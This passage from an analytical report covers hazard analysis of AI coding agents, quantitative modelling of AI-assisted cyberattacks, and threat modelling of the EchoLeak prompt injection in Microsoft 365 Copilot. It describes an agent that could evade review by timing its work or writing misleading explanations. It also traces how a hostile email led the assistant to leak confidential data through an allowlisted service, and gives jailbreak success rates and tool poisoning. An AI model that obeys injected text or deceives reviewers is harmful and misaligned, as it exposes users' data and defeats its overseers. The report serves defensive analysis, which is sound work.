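Carlucci and colleagues also find that a senior safety executive can expand deployment by authorising temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but that nobody is named as having matching authority to reduce deployment. The gap looks narrower in their own table, which gives the same executive the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment when the company decides whether to scale up. But nobody is assigned the power to pause a model already in use, or to pass its work to a weaker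 but more trusted model, if confidence in it drops. That case is more urgent, and the missing assignment could explain a slow stop, because people would have to spend time finding out who may pause the model.

These gaps are in public documents, and a company may have an internal rota that names the responsible person for every hour of the day. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that outsiders still cannot check such a rota. An auditor can therefore use STECA to draw up a list of specific questions, but not to judge how well a company governs its agents.

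### When ordinary variation adds up

In STPA, the analyst looks for instructions that could become unsafe. FRAM (functional resonance analysis method), which Hollnagel described in a 2012 book, starts from the fact that everyday work varies. People hurry, requests are vague and reports arrive late, usually without consequence. The analyst looks for ways several acceptable variations could combine into an unacceptable result.

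A FRAM model consists of functions, which are activities rather than people or parts. A function can have an input, an output, preconditions, resources, controls and time limits. Two functions are connected when the output of one serves as, for example, the input or control of the other. Carlucci and colleagues used six functions.

| Function | Performed by | How it varies |
|---|---|---|
| Develop software with the agent | Developer | Instructions may be precise or vague |
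| Generate and run code | Agent | Code may be sound or subtly wrong, with a convincing explanation either way |
| Integrate changes into the codebase | Automated tests and reviewers | Review may be careful or cursory |
| Monitor the agent | Automated monitors and analysts | Warnings may be accurate or not, and may come after the review |
| Provide computing infrastructure | Platform engineers | Assumed stable |
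| Set policies and permissions | Safety team and leadership | Assumed stable, except over months |

They found four patterns. In the first, safeguards drift together. The company grants exceptions, removes alerts that never seem to catch anything, and leaves review rules unchanged while the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressure to work faster, and the function that sets policies affects the other safeguards at once. FRAM doesn't calculate the combined effect, but if four independent safeguards each drifted from missing one problem in ten to two in ten, 16 times as many problems would get past all four.

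The second pattern is sudden. The company upgrades the model overnight, while the monitors remain set up for the old one.

The third builds up in the codebase. The agent reads existing code before it writes more, so it uses its own earlier work as an example. If it habitually leaves out a security check, the omission can spread to the tests and documentation, and reviewers may eventually regard code without the check as normal.

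In the fourth pattern, the reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with its code. The explanation shapes what the reviewer expects to see, so they confirm what the agent says it did instead of judging the code independently. More time would not necessarily help, because a careful reviewer also reads the explanation. A company could test this by giving some reviewers the code without the explanation and comparing how many planted errors each group finds.

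Carlucci and colleagues discarded two other patterns. In one, information leaked out through side effects of the agent's work, which they judged unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. In the other, the safeguards' own software gradually decayed, which turned out to be a matter of ordinary software maintenance. Reporting the discarded patterns makes the remaining four more credible, because it shows that the researchers did not keep every pattern the method produced.

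Some of the four are more distinctive than others. An analyst using PHASE, the version of STPA for AI, would already consider what happens when a model's abilities change, so they would probably find the overnight upgrade. Several safeguards drifting together is harder to find with STPA, because the analyst examines one instruction at a time.

FRAM fits this company imperfectly. Analysts normally observe people at work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents about how the work should happen, so they do not know whether any of the four patterns has occurred. FRAM also assumes that technology varies little, and they had to override this assumption because the agent's output varies as much as a person's.

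A more serious limit is that FRAM assumes everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent trying to evade review would vary its behavior deliberately. It could wait for a hurried reviewer or write its explanation to mislead. The four patterns describe how safeguards might weaken without such an agent. The agent could then exploit that weakness, but FRAM gives the analyst no way to work out what it would do. The STPA table and Barrett and colleagues' checklist do include deceptive feedback and evasion.

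### What the law requires

Two sets of rules already bear on these gaps. According to Carlucci and colleagues, California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for advanced AI, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to assess and manage catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, including the risk that models get around oversight. Developers must also summarize that risk every quarter, protect whistleblowers, and report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

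Developers can follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code calls on them to evaluate and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, which it defines as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in Barrett et al.).

Two of the four tasks without a named owner, assessing catastrophic risk and reporting incidents, are therefore legal duties in California. A company could carry out both without telling the public who is responsible, so the lack of a named owner does not show that anyone has broken the law. But a company could also meet the reporting deadline, by reporting an incident within 24 hours, and still have taken far too long to halt its agent. The EU definition is more relevant to this problem because it mentions shutting a model down, but Carlucci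 and colleagues find that neither set of rules defines loss of control precisely enough for consistent oversight.

A published framework also cannot reveal drift, since the work may change while the document stays the same. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that developers regularly report how long they take to act on an alert, how much AI-written code there is per reviewer, and how many exceptions to the rules have built up and for how long. Current law does not generally require these figures. Some of them could help an attacker, so the researchers propose publishing summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence.

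### Different analysts and AI analysts

Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts working from the same documents would draw different diagrams and find different hazards. Simon Mylius's earlier STPA of a coding agent, from 2025, concentrated on the loss of sensitive information, while theirs adds the loss of human control. They argue that the methods make such choices visible so that others can challenge them. That is an advantage over an unexplained opinion, but a company still would not know how many hazards a second team would add. They do not rank their findings, because estimating severity and likelihood would require data that only developers have.

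One language model generated about 250 specific scenarios for the STPA, and another copy of it grouped these into the 35 general causes in the final table. The researchers also used a model to suggest FRAM patterns. They reviewed the output, but they warn that such help can skew which scenarios people consider.

Other researchers have measured how well language models carry out STPA. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried ChatGPT on an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. In the 2025 journal version, Qi and colleagues report that instructions written specifically for STPA improved the results, but that ChatGPT's analyses were generally more conservative and less comprehensive. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell, Sujan and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini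 carry out STPA and FRAM without help. Neither model applied systems thinking or followed up on its earlier answers, which is a serious fault because each step in these methods builds on the last.

Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues obtained much better scores in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025). They gave GPT-4o the losses, the hazards and a picture of the control diagram for an aircraft's brakes, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions (78 per cent) and 49 of the scenarios (98 per cent) correct and useful.

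The 98 per cent is too generous. The list of hazards included examples from unrelated systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were based on those. One described a communication error that stops a satellite from collecting scientific data, although the system being analysed was an aircraft's brakes. The reviewers marked all 22 correct and useful. If those 22 are counted as failures, 27 of the 50 scenarios pass, or 54 per cent, close to the "about half" that Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite from an earlier study. The example also came from the standard STPA handbook, so GPT-4o may have seen it in training. The scores show only how many of the model's suggestions were good, not how many hazards it missed.

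The model was more convincing as a checker. When Raeisdanaei and colleagues had it match hazards to losses, it found a link missing from the handbook, between exposing a bystander to radiation and injuring them.

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent omissions with a program that creates a blank for every combination of controller, instruction and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each blank or explain why it does not apply. Even so, across a car's emergency brake, a medical pump and a drone's landing system, the average number of unsafe control actions ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. The program can only create blanks for controllers and instructions that the model has already named, so a model that draws a simpler diagram gets fewer blanks.

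Repeating the analysis with the same model usually changed the count much less. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and system, the variation between runs was 12 per cent or lower. The choice of model can affect the count more than random variation between runs, and a company that ran one model several times could mistake consistent results for a complete analysis. Tetteh and colleagues had no human experts score the analyses, so nobody knows how many of the 183 were useful or how many real hazards were missing from the 45.

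They also withdrew one of their own results. An early run had suggested that the model found more hazards in AI tools when given a stronger set of written principles. When they repeated the test with fixed settings, the model found the most hazards with no principles.

Newer models would probably be more accurate than the ones in these studies, but letting a coding agent draft its own hazard analysis would create another of the eight hazards on Carlucci and colleagues' list, in which a system influences the criteria that people use to evaluate it. Using a model from another company would be safer, but that model might still miss some of the same hazards as the agent.

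## The steps of an AI-assisted cyberattack

The steps of a cyberattack are better known than the steps by which a company might lose control of its coding agent, because security companies and governments have studied real attacks for years. Nobody has agreed on the steps to losing control, which is partly why outsiders cannot yet reliably quantify that risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study from SaferAI, uses what is known about real attacks to estimate in dollars how much harm AI could add.

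The capability thresholds in those frameworks do not measure how many people would misuse an ability, whom they would target, or how much harm the victims would suffer. Touzet and colleagues therefore describe capability scores as an input to a risk model rather than its output.

### Nine scenarios and four factors

Each of the nine scenarios combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. They range from a lone amateur tricking a small firm into paying a false invoice to a leading state's cyber unit stealing designs for missiles and aircraft. The seven in between are data theft with bought passwords, the sale of stolen access to other criminals, floods of traffic that knock a service offline, ransomware attacks (in which the attacker locks a victim's files and demands payment) on small and on large companies, and sabotage of small and of large electricity networks.

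For each scenario, Murray and colleagues estimate

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The analysis covers three cases: a world without useful AI, attackers with the best AI of October 2025, and attackers whose AI can solve every task in two chosen tests. The four factors are multiplied together, so if AI raised each by a fifth, the damage would roughly double (1.2⁴ = 2.07).

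Their most fully documented scenario is ransomware against small companies. They estimate that, without AI, 10 criminal groups would each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4 per cent chance of success and $0.8 million of damage per successful attack, or about $102 million of damage a year in total.

The published calculations show how uncertain these inputs are. The researchers estimate the number of groups by starting with 200 gangs of about ten people and keeping the 40 per cent that they assume target companies of this size. Of those, they keep the 40 per cent that both steal and lock data, and then the 29 per cent that get in through a flaw in public-facing software. That leaves about nine, which they round to ten, with a plausible range from 1 to 40. A calculation based on working hours gives 150 attempts a year, and another based on past successes gives 350. The second assumes that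 about 10 per cent of attempts succeed. Using the study's own figure of 6.4 per cent instead would give about 550 attempts, which is above the researchers' plausible range.

### Nine steps that must all succeed

Murray and colleagues based the chance of success on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 aims, called tactics, and the many techniques that serve them. They kept the tactics whose failure would ruin the attack and joined them, in effect, under one AND gate. They had considered drawing an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes through one network, but decided against it because a single network would not represent thousands of different victims and because experts would have had to estimate too many probabilities.

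In the ransomware scenario, two preparation tactics have a 100 per cent chance of success, since an attempt counts only once the attacker is ready. The researchers omit three others, leaving nine. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how much the overall chance of success would grow if AI made each step certain to succeed and changed nothing else.

| Tactic | What the attacker must do | Chance without AI | Largest possible gain |
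|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Get into the network | 60% | ×1.67 |
| Execution | Run code there | 50% | ×2.00 |
| Privilege escalation | Gain an administrator's powers | 70% | ×1.43 |
| Discovery | Find the important machines and files | 85% | ×1.18 |
| Lateral movement | Reach other machines | 65% | ×1.54 |
| Collection | Gather data worth stealing | 90% | ×1.11 |
| Command and control | Stay in contact with the intruding software | 90% | ×1.11 |
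| Exfiltration | Send the data out | 85% | ×1.18 |
| Impact | Lock the victim's files | 80% | ×1.25 |
| All nine | | 6.4% | ×15.6 |

A bottleneck is a step that limits the success of the whole attack. In a hypothetical attack whose three steps succeed 80, 5 and 50 per cent of the time, the overall chance of success is 2 per cent. If AI raises the middle step from 5 to 50 per cent, the overall chance rises tenfold, to 20 per cent. If AI instead raises the first step from 80 to 95 per cent, the overall chance rises only to about 2.4 per cent. A test of the first step alone would then show a 95 per cent success rate, even though the whole attack would still fail about 98 per cent of the time.

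The ransomware table has no step like that. Execution is the step least likely to succeed, and even perfect help there could only double the total. This is partly because the baseline describes gangs that already carry out such attacks. It mostly excludes people who would fail at one step nearly every time, and if AI made them competent, the change would appear as more attackers. Murray and colleagues admit that their method handles this badly for a kind of attack that doesn't happen yet, because the baseline is then zero attackers and zero attempts, which stay zero under any multiplier.

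### Asking experts what a test score means

No records show how an AI's test score changes the odds of a real attack, so the researchers used expert elicitation, a structured way of asking experts for their judgments that is meant to limit the influence of outspoken participants and overconfidence. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached, nine agreed to take part, and these nine worked only on ransomware against small companies.

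The questions tied each factor to one of two tests. Cybench consists of 40 competition-style hacking puzzles. BountyBench uses real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. For each factor, the experts considered five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they imagined that criminals had an AI able to solve it and all easier ones, then gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. With ten factors, each person gave 50 sets of estimates. The experts then compared their reasons in a workshop and answered a second and final time.

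The experts disagreed most about quantities, such as how many new gangs would appear. Some thought technical skill was not the main barrier, since gangs that supply ransomware vet their partners, and one gang had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to manage without such a partnership. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI that is good at code would be any better at negotiating a ransom. Some answers were careless. One expert's value for an AI-assisted attack was a third of the baseline, and another expert gave the same value for every task, regardless of difficulty.

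For the other eight scenarios, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced the estimates by playing five experts with different backgrounds. In the one scenario where its estimates could be compared with human ones, its probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower, and the humans' estimates of the increase in total damage were sometimes more than ten times larger than the model's. The five simulated experts also disagreed less than the humans did, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because they all share one model's blind spots.

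### From guesses to a range of losses

The researchers then put the estimates into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect quantities and each quantity depends directly only on those with arrows pointing to it. The test results sit at the top, with arrows to the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the steps and the damage. When an analyst sets the test results to a higher level, everything below them changes at once.

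Since every estimate is a range, the network combines them using Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picks one expert, draws a random value for each factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values and records the damage. It repeats this 100,000 times for the published ransomware table, and the recorded results form a distribution. Taking all the values in one round from the same expert reduces the false precision that comes from independent draws, since an expert who expects many new attackers may also expect more attempts from each.

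Based on the simulated experts' estimates, the most likely yearly damage from ransomware against small companies is $103 million with the AI of October 2025. The 5th percentile is $9 million and the 95th is $1.7 billion, about 200 times as much. With AI that solves every test task, the most likely figure is $196 million, and the same range runs from $30 million to $2.9 billion. The two ranges mostly overlap. Subtracting the $102 million baseline from either most likely figure would not give the effect of AI, because the baseline is a product of single best guesses, whereas the simulation combines whole ranges.

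The AI of October 2025 raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in the amateur's invoice fraud. The researchers had chosen only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so this count is less telling than it looks. In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimate fell. The simulated experts argued that clumsy tools might slow down skilled attackers, but part of the fall comes from the shape of the ranges they gave. Suppose a quantity is most likely 10 but could be anything from 1 to 40. The study's formula for quantities gives a mean of 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps 10 as the most likely value but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the mean drops to 10 and the estimated risk falls by about a quarter.

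No single factor drove the increases in every scenario, and the number of attempts was never the largest driver. The tactics that gained most overall were execution, impact and initial access, though initial access became less likely to succeed in some scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They hope publishing them will let experts find the specific numbers they disagree on, and the working shown for attackers and attempts makes that possible.

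### Bottlenecks measured by cost

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) looked for bottlenecks by estimating the cost of each phase of an attack. They first chose seven typical kinds of attack, based on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Ten Google attack specialists then estimated how many working days and how much money each phase of 13 famous attacks, including the WannaCry ransomware of 2017, would take a Google expert of median skill without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues call a phase a bottleneck if it accounts for at least 10 per cent of an attack's cost.

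The most expensive phases were weaponisation (preparing the tools), at 36 per cent of the cost on average, and reconnaissance (studying the target), at 19 per cent. These correspond roughly to the two preparatory tactics that the SaferAI ransomware model sets to 100 per cent. The findings are compatible because the cost study measures what makes an attack expensive to start, while the SaferAI model covers what makes it fail after that. Cheaper preparation should appear in the SaferAI model as more attackers or more attempts, so someone who read only the table of nine steps could wrongly conclude that help with preparation hardly matters.

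The cost of an attack is the sum of the costs of its phases, whereas its chance of success is the product of their chances. Making only some phases cheaper therefore has a limited effect on an attacker's budget. If AI halved the cost of both preparatory phases, the whole attack would cost about 28 per cent less, and the same money would pay for 1.4 times as many attacks. Even if preparation became free, the money would pay for only 2.2 times as many, unless AI also made the other phases cheaper.

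Bottlenecks also move as models improve. When Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, it solved 11 of 50 challenges. It succeeded 40 per cent of the time at avoiding detection and related skills, but only 6 per cent of the time at exploiting flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the reverse pattern. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52 per cent on evasion, compared with Sol's 51. Because the scores come from different challenges, the change in which skill was weaker matters more than the size of the change. An analyst could not see this change in the SaferAI ransomware model, which spreads evasion across other steps instead of treating it as a separate one.

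### How fast the inputs age

The "best AI" in the SaferAI study was a rough approximation even in October 2025. On BountyBench, the leading system had solved five of 47 tasks, which the researchers ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. Because their network requires a single cut-off, they assumed the system could solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. They also note that the public results lagged behind the newest models.

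Fourteen months later, the UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Security specialists had reviewed its design, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer".

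Such jumps are less surprising when an attack has many steps, because a small improvement at each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing. Earlier in 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish another of the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, which has 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, a success rate of 96.3 per cent per step would produce that result. At 99.5 per cent per step, the model would finish 85 per cent of the time.

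The test conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, but this is compatible with a true success rate of about 78 per cent under the same conditions, and all the runs used one network. The result is strong evidence that the model can find its way through a carefully built network when nobody interferes, but much weaker evidence about its chance of getting past people who are trying to stop it.

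Even so, it undermines one of the SaferAI inputs. The figure of 150 attempts a year for a gang of ten assumes about five working days of human labour per attempt. The quickest Zero Energy run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. At that price, 200 attempts would cost $10,000, and such a gang has resources of about $1 million. If criminals had an AI that worked this well on real targets, labour would no longer limit the number of attempts. The remaining limits would be those that some of the experts had stressed, such as the fear of attracting the police. The model's highest setting doesn't help here, because it means only that an AI can solve every task in the two tests, so an AI that can just do this gets the same setting as a much stronger one.

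### Linked steps and changed routes

The steps of an attack are statistically dependent, as containment and goal safety were in the superintelligence fault tree. Suppose half of all companies are poorly defended, so that each of three steps works 80 per cent of the time, and half are well defended, so that each works 20 per cent of the time. On average each step works half the time, and multiplying the averages gives a 12.5 per cent chance that all three succeed. The true figure is 26 per cent, because attackers who pass the first step are mostly inside poorly defended companies. Their chance of passing the second step is 68 per cent and, if they pass it, their chance at the third is about 76 per cent.

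Murray and colleagues ask experts for probabilities that depend on the previous step, and their network accounts for a better AI helping with several steps at once. But the experts have to adjust for weak victims mentally, and when an attacker repeats a step on several machines, the experts must combine all the repetitions into one number. The researchers acknowledge that this may make the estimates worse.

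The model also gives each scenario a single route, while real attackers choose among several. If one route succeeds 6 per cent of the time and another 4 per cent, an attacker facing a defence that cuts the first to 1 per cent can switch to the second and still succeed 4 per cent of the time. AI can also cause attackers to switch. The calculation for small companies includes only the 29 per cent of gangs that enter through a software flaw. If AI made this route so easy that the other gangs adopted it, the number of attackers in the scenario would more than triple, even with no new criminals. A fall in other scenarios would offset some of that increase, so adding up separately estimated increases could exaggerate the total.

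The researchers paired small and large targets to check whether attackers were moving up to richer victims. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware and mixed evidence for electricity networks.

### From a test network to real damage

The SaferAI model leaves out defenders' responses to attacks, on the grounds that attackers probably adopt AI faster. The AI Security Institute has said that its simulated networks have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. According to Irregular, GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets, although the company judges that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

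Attackers also need access to the AI, which Murray and colleagues assume they have in full. They suggest that a later version could multiply the result by the chance of getting past a model's safeguards. That chance is hard to work out from a published score, because it also depends on how many tries an attacker gets and how many answers they need. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each try were independent, an attacker who could try five phrasings of one request would get an answer from Astra 36 per cent of the time, while one who needed answers to five different requests would almost never get them all.

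These safeguards matter less for models that anyone can download and modify. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes an analysis in which the AI Security Institute estimates that such models are four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. The institute cautions that open-weight models may not repeat the most recent jumps in performance on the same schedule.

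Finally, the damage from an attack depends on more than breaking in. In the ransomware scenario, about 30 per cent of victims pay, and recovery makes up four-fifths of the estimated $815,000 cost per attack. Both figures depend heavily on the victim's backups, insurance and policy on paying. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench measures these factors, and the researchers say the size of a ransom may have little to do with either test.

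## Hostile text in an office assistant

An outsider can also attack a company through its own AI. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make it leak private data to the sender, without the employee clicking on anything. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May and disclosed it on 11 June.

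GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public database of security flaws, reproduces Microsoft's one-sentence description of the flaw, in which "AI command injection" let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. According to the entry, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation. Microsoft told customers they had nothing to install.

### From an outside message to an outside server

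Security analysts often start with a data-flow diagram to find openings like this one. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) lists the parts of such a diagram as external entities, processes, data stores, and the flows between them. Here the attacker is an external entity and the mailbox is a data store. The processes are retrieval (the search for relevant emails and files), the model, and the app that displays its answers.

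The attacker's email sits in the employee's mailbox. When the employee later asks Copilot about a project, retrieval adds the email to the model's prompt along with confidential documents. The model follows the email's instructions and writes an answer containing an image URL that includes some of the confidential text. When the app tries to load the image, its request sends that text to the attacker's server.

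The analyst then marks the trust boundaries, the lines between zones with different privileges. The data in EchoLeak crossed four of them.

| Boundary | What crossed it | Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside world to mailbox | The email | Ordinary email security | Delivered a message that looked like normal business |
| Mailbox to model | The email's text, now part of the prompt | A classifier that looks for hostile instructions | Missed them |
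| Model to app | An answer with an outside address in it | A filter that removes outside links | Missed one way of writing a link |
| App to internet | The request for the image | A list of sites the app may contact | Allowed it, because a listed Microsoft service passed the request on |

Analysts don't always agree on whether a flaw crosses a boundary. Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10, while analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, partly because only Microsoft judged that the harm reached beyond the vulnerable component.

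### Why the second boundary is different

Prompt injection is text that gets a model to act against the wishes of its developer or user. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the subject, describes what a model receives as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the developer's standing instructions, u is the user's message and d is everything else, such as documents, web pages, tool results and stored memories. The model should obey s and u and treat d only as information. The hostile text is in u in a direct injection and in d in an indirect one.

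EchoLeak was an indirect prompt injection. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that the user of an email assistant has little reason to attack it, since the assistant can access only what the user already can. An outsider, who lacks that access, has a great deal to gain from an attack.

The problem is that the model receives s, u and d as one stream of text. Databases once had a similar problem, when attackers typed commands into forms meant for names. Developers solved it by setting the structure of a database query before inserting the user's input. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) argues that this solution depends on the strict grammar of database languages. Ordinary language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions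 wherever they appear.

Developers can mark or encode the outside text and tell the model not to obey anything in it, a technique Microsoft (2025) calls Spotlighting. Microsoft classes this as a probabilistic defence, meaning that it makes an attack less likely to work. A deterministic defence would guarantee that a particular attack fails.

### Which parts failed

Two safeguards, the classifier and the link filter, failed, but nearly everything else worked as intended. The mailbox accepted an email, retrieval found text that seemed relevant, and the app displayed an image. The list of approved sites allowed a request to a Microsoft service that was on it, and that service fetched an outside address, as it was designed to do. But a list of approved sites protects data only if none of those sites will forward a request to an unapproved address. As with the rental cars on the ferries, the problem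 lay in the interaction between components that were each reasonable on their own.

The designers made the most consequential decision earlier, when they let retrieval put strangers' emails and confidential files into the same prompt. Reddy and Gujral argue that the attack "fails by design" if Copilot never uses emails from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. That rule would also exclude genuine emails from new customers.

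Their table of defences makes this advice less clear, because it lists the same measure as failing to stop the automatic leak. They ran no experiments and call the table theoretical in one sentence, but they refer to "our tests" in another. Their account of the path is more reliable than their ranking of the repairs, but it also relies on what Aim and others had published, because Microsoft's filters are proprietary.

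### STRIDE

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg set out at Microsoft in 1999. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), a textbook chapter, recommends writing out the six letters and considering each in turn for the system. The answers below cover the flow from the mailbox to the model and its consequences.

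| Threat | Question | Answer for EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Can anyone pose as someone else? | The attacker needs no forged address, but the model obeys the email as if the employee had written it |
| Tampering | Can anyone change data or code without permission? | Nobody alters a file, but the email changes the model's task |
| Repudiation | Can anyone plausibly deny what they did? | The answer leaves out the email, so the employee cannot see what shaped it |
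| Information disclosure | Can data reach someone without a right to it? | Yes, when the app requests the image |
| Denial of service | Can anyone make the system unusable? | Not here, though hostile text might tell an assistant to refuse every request |
| Elevation of privilege | Can anyone gain more access than they should have? | Yes, an outsider with no account benefits from the employee's access |

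The checklist is useful because it requires the analyst to ask all six questions even about a flow as routine as incoming email. An analyst who applied it to Copilot in 2024 could well have written "outsider gains employee's access" in the last row.

They could also have stopped at tampering. The usual protection against tampering is to check that data arrived unaltered, and the hostile email did. STRIDE focuses on who may read or change data. It does not cover whether a component might treat data as an instruction, because in most software a programmer has already decided what counts as an instruction.

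Researchers have tried to fix this in different ways. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category, A, for attacks specific to AI agents. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) keeps six but redefines tampering as data or model poisoning that permanently changes behaviour. EchoLeak fits that definition badly, since it left the model unchanged. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) splits tampering by whether hostile data enters where software assembles the prompt or where it dispatches tool calls. This split seems the most useful of the three changes, because it shows developers where a safeguard has to go.

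Adding a category to STRIDE would not help with a flow that the analyst never examines. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) applied STRIDE to a healthcare assistant with eight trust zones. It treated every flow between zones as a possible attack path and assumed that flows within a zone were secure, which is a normal way to keep the work manageable. But the damage in the Copilot case began inside the prompt, where the stranger's email sat next to the confidential files with no boundary between them.

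### An attack tree for the same leak

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts the attacker's goal at the top of a tree and the ways of reaching it below, joined by the same AND and OR gates as in a fault tree. In its example, a thief can open a safe by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open or arranging beforehand for someone to install it badly. Each item at the bottom of the tree gets a value, such as a cost. An OR gate takes the cost of its cheapest branch, and an AND gate adds up the costs of its branches.

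Suppose an attacker wants to read a company's confidential plans. The attacker could bribe an employee for $20,000 or go through the assistant. Going through the assistant means getting past the classifier ($6,000 of effort) AND the link filter ($3,000). The attacker must then either wait for the employee to click on a link (no further cost) OR get past the list of approved sites so that the data is sent out without a click ($4,000). These figures are illustrative.

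The cheapest attack costs $9,000 and needs a click, while the cheapest that needs no click costs $13,000. If the company removes the careless entry from its list of approved sites, the no-click attack becomes impossible, but the other still costs $9,000. If it repairs the link filter instead, both become impossible and the attacker has to resort to bribery. Reddy and Gujral's account supports the structure of this tree, since the leak already worked with a click before Aim found a way to make it automatic. Applying STRIDE one flow at a time would not have shown that one repair blocks both attacks.

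The tree covers only the attacks its analyst thought of. Schneier warned that the analyst may always have forgotten one, and advised passing the tree to someone else, repeatedly, over months if necessary. Another way of writing a link would be a new branch, and the repaired filter would not stop it.

The sums above left out the branch "the model obeys the email". Schneier's simplest trees mark each item as possible or impossible, but a language model may obey a hostile email on one attempt and not on another. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, against attackers who adapted their injections in coding tasks. The attackers succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. If each attempt had been an independent 4.7 per cent chance, a hundred would have succeeded more than 99 per cent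 of the time, so some targets evidently resist better than others. But sending a hundred emails costs almost nothing, so an analyst should mark this branch "possible".

The two methods work well together. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) used STRIDE to collect threats to a healthcare assistant, then arranged them in trees that also include the defences.

### Tools and memory

Copilot could not send an email on its own, so the attacker had to extract data through the way Copilot displayed its answer. An agent with tools gives an attacker more direct routes. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) applied STRIDE to this protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Most of the threats it lists are tampering or information disclosure. Tool poisoning, in which an attacker puts hostile text in a tool's description,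 is among the most common attacks. A data-flow diagram for an agent therefore needs an arrow into the model from every tool whose description the model can see, even if it never uses the tool.

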